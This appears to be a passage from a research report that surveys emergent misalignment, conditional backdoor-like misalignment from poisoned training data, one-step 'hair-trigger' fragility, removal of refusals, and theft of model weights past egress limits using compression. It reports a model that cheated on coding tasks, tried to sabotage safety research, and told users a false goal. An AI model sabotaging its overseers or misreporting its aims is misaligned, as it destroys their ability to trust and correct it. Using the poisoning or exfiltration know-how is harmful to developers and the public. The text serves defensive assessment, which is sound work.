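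A model can also pick up misalignment from another model. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used a misaligned "teacher" model to train "students" on harmless prompts. The students picked up the misalignment even when they wrote all the text themselves and the teacher only supplied the probability of each word. Student and teacher had started from the same aligned model, and Evans said this kind of transfer is strongest between models with a shared origin. A developer who only screens training examples one by one could therefore miss both routes.

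### Which models are susceptible

Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect much less dependable in open-weight models than in GPT-4o. They trained 12 open-weight models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They compared each with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can slightly erode a model's good behaviour. Only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly worse than their copies in both training runs. Three others did so in one run. Larger models tended to be more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67.

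Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, saw no clear relationship with model size. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, using only prompts on subjects outside the training. Their result is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's, who saw a consistent effect only above 200 billion parameters, because the largest model Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tested had 70 billion.

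Their measure takes some explaining. If a model shows a behaviour at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ after it, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now does it every time. For deception, Google's Gemma 4 31B had a shift of 0.425. A model that had been deceptive half the time would, with that shift, be deceptive about 71% of the time. Averaged over all eight behaviours, Gemma 4 shifted by only 0.079, against 0.565 for the worst model, Ministral 3 14B. The eight questions from the original experiment can miss such changes altogether. Across these models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions but did increase discrimination.

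The two newest models were the least susceptible. In one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, the rate of bad behaviour rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%. This may not be due to better safety training, because three-quarters of the model's layers use an unusual design and the adapters did not modify an important part of those layers. Training other parts of the model might produce a different result.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect is easy to avoid. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies during training and found that most models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs with the effect, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Betley and colleagues had concluded from saved copies of a different model that stopping early would not work. The answer matters a good deal to a company that wants to fine-tune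 a model without making it misaligned, but much less for sabotage, since a saboteur has no reason to stop early.

Evans told Qureshi in mid-2026 that it was hard to study how the effect varies with a model's strength, and that this wasn't well understood, but that bigger models were "not avoiding this problem". The interview's written summary goes further and calls stronger models more vulnerable. Evans was more confident that stronger models are better at deceiving people when they do become misaligned. He gave the example of a model that Anthropic had trained in a realistic setting where it learned to cheat on programming tasks. When Anthropic had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. A weaker model couldn't have helped enough with the code to do that.

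### A new character or a new goal

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many features, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad data, tested them by steering, and kept the ten with the most control over misalignment. The strongest was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. A reasoning model they had rewarded for insecure code sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" character.

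On their account, a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on. Training on insecure code then strengthens whichever characters would plausibly write it, and the rest of their behaviour comes along. Evans put a similar idea in terms of prior probabilities, which can be written as

$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{character}) \times P(\text{examples} \mid \text{character})$$

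Suppose, using invented numbers, that a generally malicious character has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, and one who is malicious about Python code but kind about everything else has a prior of 1 in 10 million. Both would write the insecure code equally readily, so the examples don't change their relative odds, and the generally malicious character remains 1,000 times as probable. Evans stressed that this isn't a full explanation, because networks can also learn very specific habits.

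Later work supports parts of this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made a previously well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text matching these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that other features weaken during the harmful training, and that strengthening some of them can restore good behaviour.

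A complete switch of character doesn't fit all the evidence, though. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activity to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training examples. The further a prompt was from those examples, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead prompted a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference. Rewriting the training examples in another format, for example turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%.

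Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more readily to a new subject than to a new kind of task, so a model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a bad summary of a medical text. The change looks like a shift in character that is strongest in situations resembling the training.

The behaviour doesn't look like a new goal. Betley and colleagues describe it as "diffuse, non-goal-directed", and the harmful answers served no common purpose. The mix of harmful answers also varied with the training data. Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

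Still, a model that takes on a character can also take on aims. The model that identified as Hitler talked about expanding Germany's territory. Anthropic's cheating model sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that its goal was to be helpful. Its attempted sabotage is the closest any of these models came to pursuing a goal, but it doesn't establish that the model had a lasting one.

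The closeness argument also requires the change to leave the model's skills intact, which it mostly does. Six of the eight models that Domingues and colleagues trained stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original average on tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions. The other two lost about six points. Coherence suffered more, with the share of coherent answers falling by 26.5 points in the worst case. That loss would matter to somebody who wanted a dangerous agent and not just an offensive chatbot.

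### How easily the change reverses

A small amount of good data seems to undo the misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that 120 examples of secure code returned the misaligned GPT-4o to a misalignment score of 0% on its test. Training on correct health advice instead brought the score down to 0.5%. Askin and colleagues also restored their models with good examples of nearly any task, regardless of which task had caused the misalignment.

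These tests missed misalignment that some prompts could still bring out. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could look well behaved on the usual questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt shared a feature with the insecure-code training, such as a request to format the reply as code.

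The same thing happened when the researchers mixed good and bad examples from the start. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when it had to answer in a code format. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model's answers were harmless when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

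A saboteur who slips a modest number of bad examples into a developer's ordinary training data might therefore make the model misbehave only under a hidden condition, without having to design that condition. Ordinary safety tests would probably miss it unless one of the prompts resembled the bad examples. Looking inside the model may work better. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. A developer who discovers tampering should go back to a trusted copy of the weights, since retraining the altered model may only hide the problem.

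### Misalignment after a single training step

In January 2026, researchers at the University of Southern California and Google reported a much more extreme case. A single training step moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error on a batch of examples:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $L$ is the error and $\alpha$ is the step size. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that two networks can give identical answers to every possible question and still react completely differently to the same training step.

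A network with two weights shows why. It multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, so it returns its input unchanged both when $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ and when $a = 0.1$ and $b = 10$. Suppose both versions train for one step on the example "for an input of 1, return 1.1", with $\alpha = 0.1$ and half the squared error as $L$. In the first version, both weights rise to 1.01, and the network returns 1.02 for an input of 1. In the second, $a$ doubles to 0.2 while $b$ barely changes, and the network returns 2.00. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the answers the networks gave before training.

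With two weights, the trick only changes how far the answer moves. In a real network, $a$ and $b$ are large matrices, which give enough freedom to choose where it moves as well. For any forbidden answer and any batch of training examples, however harmless, some version of the network behaves perfectly now but gives the forbidden answer after one training step on that batch. A layer that is $h$ numbers wide can hide up to $h - 1$ such answers. A black-box test, which examines only a model's replies to prompts, can't rule this out, however many prompts it uses.

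The researchers then built language models that behaved this way. The table shows the share of harmful requests in one standard set that each model handled safely, before and after a single training step on 32 harmless examples.

| Model | Before the step | After a step on general instructions | After a step on maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, built to be fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 92.3% |
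| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.6% |
| Mistral 7B, built to be fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 85.3% |

Other versions became dishonest or revealed information the researchers had trained them to forget. Bakman and colleagues write in a short summary of the work that the failure persists over hundreds of steps.

The ordinary models changed very little, so the experiment is not evidence that models in general are one gradient step from misalignment. The fragile models were fragile mainly in the way the researchers intended. A step on maths problems, which were unlike the examples used to build these models, had a much smaller effect. The researchers tried and failed to build models that would become misaligned after a step a tenth as large. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that such models commonly arise in normal training, and one of them calls it unlikely in *LLM Misalignment Can be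 One Gradient Step Away*, a forum post about the work.

The result means that tests of a model guarantee nothing about how it will behave after an update, even a harmless one. This is most worrying for a model from an untrusted source, or one whose training a saboteur could have influenced. Assessors should test again after every update, and apply some trial updates to a copy before relying on the original.

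### Removing refusals, and attempts to prevent it

Refusals are easier to remove than any other part of a model's character. Bakman and colleagues summarise several earlier results. In 2024, Qi and colleagues erased safety training by fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples. In 2025, Xie and colleagues did the same with as few as ten harmless examples. Wei and colleagues broke a model's safety without any training, by removing a small number of its neurons. Refusals can also weaken by accident when a company fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose. These results fit the earlier finding that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activity.

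Researchers working on tamper resistance try to build models that keep their safeguards when someone else trains them. In 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues published a method that prepares a model for hostile updates while its developer is still training it, and other groups have proposed different methods. Qi and colleagues then found ways around these defences by adapting their attacks to them. An evaluation that uses only standard attacks can therefore make a defence look much stronger than it is.

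Shaping a model's behavior during its original training doesn't seem to be enough either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose original training text differed in what it said about AI. A model trained on more text about well-behaved AI was better behaved at first. But all four became misaligned after fine-tuning, whether on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

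A reader of the forum post about the one-step result suggested instead making a model's abilities fragile, so that tampering would leave it useless. The researcher who wrote the post thought this might be feasible, but warned that it could also stop honest users from updating the model. Until a defence survives determined attempts to break it, an assessor should assume that anyone with a model's weights can easily remove its refusals.

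### Why intended values are harder to install

Improving a model's values is harder. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) experimented on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero even though the test situations were very different. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

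Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model may also behave differently when it believes somebody is retraining it, so good behaviour during training is weaker evidence that the retraining worked.

A few thousand bad examples can make a model behave badly in general, while good examples often have only a local effect. Part of this difference comes from people judging the two by different standards. A model that gives malicious answers 20% of the time is a spectacular case of misalignment, but nobody would call a model aligned because it behaves well 80% of the time. Evans gave the example of a chatbot with a billion monthly users and a 1 in 1,000 chance of really bad behaviour. Even if each user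 ran that risk only once, it would affect about a million people.

Misalignment is also a broader target than alignment. Almost any kind of misalignment is bad, Evans said, whereas developers want one very particular kind of alignment, which Anthropic takes about 100 pages to describe. Harmful training can succeed by strengthening any of the many unpleasant characters the model has already learned to imitate. Repairing GPT-4o with 120 examples was similarly easy because the model already knew how to be a helpful assistant, so neither experiment had to create a new character.

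Alignment is called shallow when a developer's training has taken hold only in some contexts. In other contexts, the model can still take on different characters, and a small amount of further training may bring one of them out. Schreiber and Goldstein's results fit this explanation, since the models that started out best behaved tended to deteriorate most. But shallow alignment can't be the whole explanation. When Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, fine-tuning on bad data made it about as misaligned as the normal version.

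The same shallowness makes it harder for a saboteur to instil a specific goal, such as quietly favouring one supplier in every task, whatever language or tools the agent is using. A few hundred examples of biased purchasing decisions might teach the agent to favour the supplier only in purchasing decisions, or make it dishonest in ways that somebody would notice. To make the goal hold everywhere, the saboteur would probably need varied training data, independent tests and several attempts, much as Anthropic does. None of these experiments measured the resources this would take.

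The saboteur does have one advantage over the developer, who needs a model to behave well in practically every conversation. The saboteur can tolerate failure, because the model may need to behave badly only once, in a situation chosen in advance. Training tends to produce this kind of behaviour, confined to a narrow context.

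## How long it would take to copy the weights out

Anyone who wants to retrain a closed model outside its developer's servers first needs a copy of its weights. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is common in data centres, moves 1 TB in about 13 minutes, so the size of the file protects the weights only if the developer limits how fast data can leave. How long the theft takes then depends on that limit, how much the thief can compress the file, and how much of the outgoing traffic the thief can use before somebody notices.

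### How big the weights are

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) mentions "multi-terabyte model weights" but doesn't give an exact size. Outsiders can get exact sizes only from open-weight models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists it as the largest open-weight release up to that time. The model uses only 104 billion parameters for any one piece of text, but different pieces use different parameters, so a thief would need all of them.

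Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model would take up 5.6 TB at two bytes per parameter, but NVIDIA notes that Moonshot trained it with four-bit weights, which reduces the file to about 1.4 TB. Mistral Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters, or 1 TB at one byte each. Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) that the French company released the model's weights on October 29, 2026.

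A reader of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post on limiting what leaves a data centre, quoted Elon Musk as saying that two closed models, Grok-3 and Grok-4, have 3 trillion parameters each and that Grok-5 will have 6 trillion. At four to eight bits per parameter, the weights would take up 1.5 to 3 TB for each of the older models and 3 to 6 TB for Grok-5.

So the largest models do take up terabytes, but developers also sell many smaller ones. A model with 100 billion parameters at four bits each takes up 50 GB, so at the same transfer speed, copying it out would take one-twentieth as long as copying out a 1 TB model.

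### How much text leaves a data centre

A developer can't set an egress limit below what its customers need to receive, so the size of the weights matters mainly relative to daily traffic. OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text a day, according to a guess in the blog post. The guess is based on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. OpenRouter handled about 1 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a day in November 2025. The guess assumes that half of these were output and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter.

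A trillion tokens at two bytes each come to 2 TB, not the 500 GB in the post, so the same assumptions give 4 TB a day for OpenAI. But the reader who quoted Musk thought that only about a tenth of all tokens are output, which would lower the figure to 0.8 TB a day.

The same reader made a separate estimate for Google, which was processing about a quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025. If a tenth of those were output, that would be about 7 TB a day, or 700 GB from each of ten data centres, though the number of data centres was a guess. Traffic had recently doubled in two months, and at that rate it would be 16 times as large eight months later. The reader settled on a range of 1 to 10 TB for both a data centre's daily output and the size of a model. On those figures, a data centre would take between 2.4 hours and ten days to send customers as many bytes of text as there are in the model.

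These totals also cover all of a company's models, while a limit might apply only to the servers that hold its best model. Prompts are inbound traffic, and any reasoning hidden from users can stay on the servers. An assessor with access to the developer shouldn't rely on public estimates, because the developer can measure how many bytes leave those servers.

### What an egress limit guarantees

If a single wire connects the servers to the outside world and can carry at most 100 GB a day, an attacker who fully controls the servers still can't send out more than that. This is true however the attacker got in and however clever the attack is. The limit is also easy to check because, by the blog post's estimate, enforcing it should take fewer than 200 lines of code, or none if the wire itself is slow enough. It has to leave room for busy periods, and one common method is to allow short bursts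 above the normal rate while still capping the day's total.

With this limit, copying 1 TB takes at least ten days. Copying it that fast would use the entire connection, so no customer would get an answer. One commenter on the post pointed out that somebody would surely notice if every request failed for 24 hours. To stay hidden, a thief would have to use a smaller share of the traffic, and at a tenth of the traffic the theft would take at least 100 days.

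In reply, the post's author separated thefts by speed. Some are over before anyone can react, while others take days or weeks, which gives people time to find and stop them. A theft that takes two years may not matter, because newer models will have overtaken the stolen one. An egress limit is meant to slow the fastest thefts to days or weeks, and the developer then relies on monitoring to catch them. Anthropic says its limits are similarly meant to make large thefts "more time-consuming and detectable", and a blogger's summary of its next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), still lists them among the company's controls.

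### From days to a chance of success

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, put these considerations into two formulas:

$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}, \qquad P = (1-p)^T$$

- $T$ is the number of days the theft takes.
- $M$ is the size of the weights before compression.
- $c$ is the fraction of that size left after compression, so 16-fold compression means $c = 1/16$.
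- $E$ is the amount of data the developer sends each user per day.
- $N$ is the number of user accounts the thief controls.
- $s$ is the fraction of the data sent to those accounts that can carry stolen weights.
- $p$ is the chance, each day, that the developer detects the theft.
- $P$ is the chance that the thief finishes before that happens.

The thief in this model has already broken into an inference server but can't enter the building. The developer inspects outgoing traffic, so the thief has to hide the weights inside ordinary-looking answers. The denominator, $E \times N \times s$, is the amount of stolen data that gets out per day.

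If a model's weights take up 1 TB, the limit on outgoing data is 100 GB a day, and a thief can use 1% of that limit unnoticed, the thief can copy 1 GB a day. An uncompressed copy would then take 1,000 days. Compressing the weights 16-fold would reduce them to 62.5 GB and the time to 62.5 days. If the developer still has a 2% chance of detecting the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing is $0.98^{1000}$, or about 1 in 600 million, for the uncompressed copy and $0.98^{62.5}$, or about 28%, for the compressed one. In the table, one input changes at a time.

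| Change to the compressed example | Days needed | Thief's chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.5 | 28% |
| A 3 TB model | 187.5 | 2% |
| Only 4-fold compression | 250 | 0.6% |
| 100-fold compression | 10 | 82% |
| 10% of the limit usable, or a limit of 1 TB a day | 6.25 | 88% |
| 0.1% of the limit usable, or a limit of 10 GB a day | 625 | 0.0003% |
| 0.1% chance of detection per day | 62.5 | 94% |
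| 10% chance of detection per day | 62.5 | 0.1% |

When $p$ is small, $P$ is roughly $e^{-pT}$, so doubling the size of the model has nearly the same effect as doubling the daily chance of detection or halving the usable share. The inputs that matter most are therefore the ones people know least about. The largest models probably differ in size by a factor of about six, but the usable share and the chance of detection could each be wrong by a factor of 100. Brown and colleagues chose their values for both without measurements from a real data centre.

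In their main scenario, the model is like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters (3.6 TB), and the thief controls 200,000 of its 100 million daily users. Each user receives ten pages of text a day, and a tenth of that data can carry stolen weights. The thief can therefore copy out 0.6 GB a day, so the theft takes 6,000 days without compression and about 188 days with 32-fold compression. They set the chance of detection at 0.1% a day, which gives the thief an 83% chance of finishing the compressed copy. If the chance of detection were 2% a day, the thief's chance of finishing would be about 2%.

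What the model produces can matter even more than compression. If every user also receives one image a day, an uncompressed theft takes 118 days instead of 6,000, and a compressed one takes less than four. This case best fits the paper's claim that compression cuts thefts from months to days. Adding half an hour of voice shortens the uncompressed theft to six days and the compressed one to about four and a half hours. A developer can avoid much of this speedup by generating images and speech on separate servers, with only a low-bandwidth text connection to the machines that hold the main model's weights.

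The formulas assume that the speed of the theft doesn't affect the chance of detection, a limitation Brown and colleagues acknowledge. A thief who takes more each day is presumably easier to spot. If each gigabyte taken in a day added 2 percentage points to that day's chance of detection, doubling the daily amount would halve the number of days but double the risk on each. The two effects would roughly cancel, so the thief's chance of success would depend on the compressed size of the model and hardly at all on the pace.

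A thief who takes everything at once is an exception, because the developer may respond to the detection too late. Using the whole 100 GB daily limit, a thief could send a 62.5 GB file in 15 hours. The developer in this example would have to notice the theft and cut the connection within that time, even on a weekend. The formula for $P$ leaves out this delay by assuming that a theft fails as soon as it is detected. It also assumes that a partial copy is worthless.

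### How far weights can shrink

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can compress the weights much further and repair some of the damage with more training. Brown and colleagues tried this on two small open models from the Qwen2 family. The table shows the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%.

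| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 16 | none | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 16 | none | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The small model lost less than two points at 14-fold compression (rounded up to 16-fold in the paper). Random weights that went through the same training scored no better than guessing, so the compressed file had preserved the model's knowledge.

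The larger model did much worse. At 11-fold compression it lost about half its lead over guessing, and it scored lower than the uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter model, which a thief could download for free instead. But the larger model got only a twentieth as much training after compression, and it might have recovered further with more. These results therefore don't settle whether large models withstand compression better or worse than small ones.

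MMLU also understates the damage to the small model. At 14-fold compression, the geometric mean probability the model gave to the correct next token in ordinary web text fell to about two-thirds of its original value. MMLU missed some of the damage from fact edits too. These scores don't show whether a compressed model could still carry out long tasks as an agent.

An earlier abstract by Brown and Mazeika, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed up to 16-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs". The 2026 paper extends the claim to 100-fold, and suggests that 160-fold may be possible for Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The evidence is that the restored weights were numerically close to the originals at 0.1 bits per parameter. The researchers lacked the resources to test what the restored model could do. Closeness is weak evidence of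 what the model can do, because an average over billions of weights can hide the loss of a few crucial ones, like those OLMo-1B needed to function.

These ratios also assume that a model starts at 16 bits per parameter, but many current models use fewer. Suppose a thief can reduce any model to one bit per parameter. If a 1 TB file contains half a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, the thief has to send 62.5 GB, as in the worked example. If it contains 2 trillion parameters at four bits each, the thief has to send 250 GB, which takes 250 days and has a 0.6% chance of success. The thief can shrink the second file only fourfold, rather than 16-fold, because the developer has already compressed it. An assessor should therefore multiply the number of parameters by the fewest bits each one needs, instead of dividing the file size by 16.

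At one bit per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 350 GB, a quarter of its released size. A volunteer-made version, QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, stores most of the weights at 2.5 bits each, reducing the model to roughly 900 GB, small enough to run on one machine with eight graphics chips. That is about a 1.6-fold reduction from the four-bit original, far from the 16-fold figure.

Brown and colleagues also looked for ways to make the weights harder to compress. Training a small model with a penalty on patterns in its weights made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress, which would add at most about six days to the 62.5 days in the worked example. Another idea is to keep rearranging the weights in ways that don't affect the model's behaviour, so that pieces copied on different days don't fit together. The researchers found an attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, but recovering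 a whole model at once was much harder. Rearranging the weights may therefore still slow a thief down, but it isn't dependable on its own.

### Compressing the customers' text

The developer can use compression too. Compressing its model's answers would let it lower the limit without cutting anyone off. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how much answers can be compressed. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic.

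Their safest method reproduces the text exactly. Machines on both sides of the wire run the same small language model, which predicts each token of the answer from the ones before it. A token to which the small model gives probability $q$ then costs about

$$-\log_2 q \text{ bits}$$

A token with a probability of 0.9 takes up 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.001 takes up 10 bits. Without compression, every token takes up nearly 17 bits. On real conversations with chatbots, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model reduced the text to 18% of its original size. Adding low-rank adapters trained on particular topics reduced it to 9%, or 10% when the software had to choose the adapter from the prompt alone. Conventional compression with gzip reduced it to 77%.

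The developer can shrink the text further by letting the wording change. When the researchers asked the large model to rewrite its solutions to competition maths problems as briefly as possible, the compressed text was 3.9% of the original size, compared with 7.3% without rewriting. The next table applies these figures to a developer that sends out 1 TB of text a day and sets the limit at exactly what its customers need. The last two columns assume a thief uses the whole connection.

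| Treatment of the customers' text | Daily limit | Time to copy 1 TB of weights | Time after 16-fold compression of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 TB | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| Exact compression, ordinary model | 180 GB | 5.6 days | 8 hours |
| Exact compression, topic adapters | 90 GB | 11 days | 17 hours |
| Brief rewriting, then compression | 39 GB | 26 days | 38 hours |

This developer could therefore keep to a limit of 100 GB a day, as in the worked example. Sending the text word for word within that limit requires the topic adapters and leaves little room for busy periods, while rewriting it more briefly leaves plenty. If the thief really can shrink the weights 16-fold, exact compression of the text doesn't quite offset that, and copying the weights out takes at least 17 hours, compared with one day if neither side compressed anything. If the thief manages only 4-fold, the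 minimum is nearly three days. Text compression is still worthwhile, because without it a thief who shrank the weights 16-fold would need only an hour and a half.

In Rinberg and colleagues' most extreme method, a weaker model outside the restricted area drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. Only the strong model's ten replies, one bit each, leave the restricted area. The questions don't have to be sent in, because the strong model's side can run a copy of the weaker model and work out what it would ask. By comparison, a typical solution to a competition maths problem takes about 18,000 bits. By the blog post's calculation, the one-day minimum would become 250 days if the method always worked.

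The method often fails. The researchers used Claude Haiku as the weak model and Claude Opus as the strong one, and tested questions that Haiku had got wrong but a stronger model could answer. After Opus's ten replies, Haiku corrected 23% to 72% of its mistakes on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. Even these figures are generous, because Opus could see the correct answers when it replied. On most of the easier tests, Haiku did about as well when it answered its own questions. On the hardest maths problems it did slightly better, correcting 11% of its mistakes compared with 7% with Opus's help.

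The exact methods also require the sender and receiver to get identical predictions from the small model, which tiny rounding differences between computers can prevent. Rewriting may suit an explanation to a person but not an agent's code or commands, where a changed word can break the task. None of these methods helps with images, sound or video, which are usually compressed already and account for most of the data when a service offers them.

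### Thefts that size doesn't slow

An egress limit restricts only data sent over the network. A four-bit copy of Kimi K3 would fit on a single portable drive, and copying it would take about 23 minutes if the drive writes 1 GB a second. Brown and colleagues exclude this kind of theft by assuming that the thief isn't inside the building. None of the calculations above apply to an employee or contractor with physical access to the machines, or to someone who finds a backup on a computer outside the area the limit covers.

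The limit also has to cover all the servers together. In the blog post's example, an attacker who has taken over 10,000 servers leaks one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1 TB model, that is 100 MB per server. If each server had its own limit of 100 GB a day, the complete model could be copied out in about a minute and a half without any server exceeding its limit. A single limit for the building prevents this, but a company that runs the same model in ten buildings needs to add their limits together, because ten buildings at 100 GB a day each let out 1 TB a day.

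A model's size offers the least protection when only a small part of the model is secret. A company may run a public open-weight model with a private low-rank adapter that holds everything it has added. The blog post puts such adapters at 10 to 200 MB. From a survey of about 20 colleagues in AI safety, its author estimates that a team's normal use of AI sends out about 0.7 GB a day. If outgoing data were limited to that rate, copying out the smallest adapter would take 20 minutes and the largest 7 or 8 hours. Compressing the team's text to 9% of its size and lowering the limit to match would raise the time for a 100 MB adapter from a few hours to roughly a day. The company would have to protect the adapter by other means, since anyone can already download the terabytes that make up the rest of the model.

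## How well the weights are guarded, and how to check

A developer's defences determine whether a thief can reach the weights, how long a slow theft can go unnoticed, and whether someone could alter the weights without stealing them. Defences that stop a criminal gang may not stop an intelligence agency, so an assessment has to start by specifying the attacker.

### Five levels of attacker and defence

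In 2024 RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everybody at random | Access controls, logs, multifactor login |
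| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Narrow interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
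| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND lists 38 ways to attack a system to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Strong defenses against one attack don't make up for weak defenses against another. Even an excellent firewall won't protect a forgotten backup on a poorly guarded computer. An assessor told that a developer has reached a certain security level should therefore ask which kind of attack the developer is least prepared for.

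RAND rates the feasibility of a single operation, but leading states can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year. If each attempt on one developer had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds would be $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%. Adding layers of defense lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. Four layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in 10,000 attempts, provided that the failures are unrelated. But if one administrator's account can switch off all four, a thief can get past them by stealing that account.

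The experts mostly agreed about the first two levels and disagreed widely about the last two. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about egress limits, which some considered extremely useful and others ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. A claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 therefore rests partly on a judgement about attackers whose methods few people have seen.

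### Where developers stood in 2026

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, hopes to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Any developer that claimed to have reached SL5 in 2026 would therefore need unusually good evidence.

Anthropic protects its strongest models under its own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is not the same as RAND's SL3. It first applied these protections to Claude Opus 4, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 security controls. They mainly address sophisticated attackers who don't work for states. Anthropic's policy at the time excluded sophisticated insiders, whereas RAND's SL3 covers insiders. Two people have to approve access to the weights, employees' computers run only approved programs, and Anthropic limits how much data can leave the systems that hold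 the weights. It at first called these data limits preliminary and hoped eventually to make them low enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to take the weights before somebody noticed. It still used the limits in 2026.

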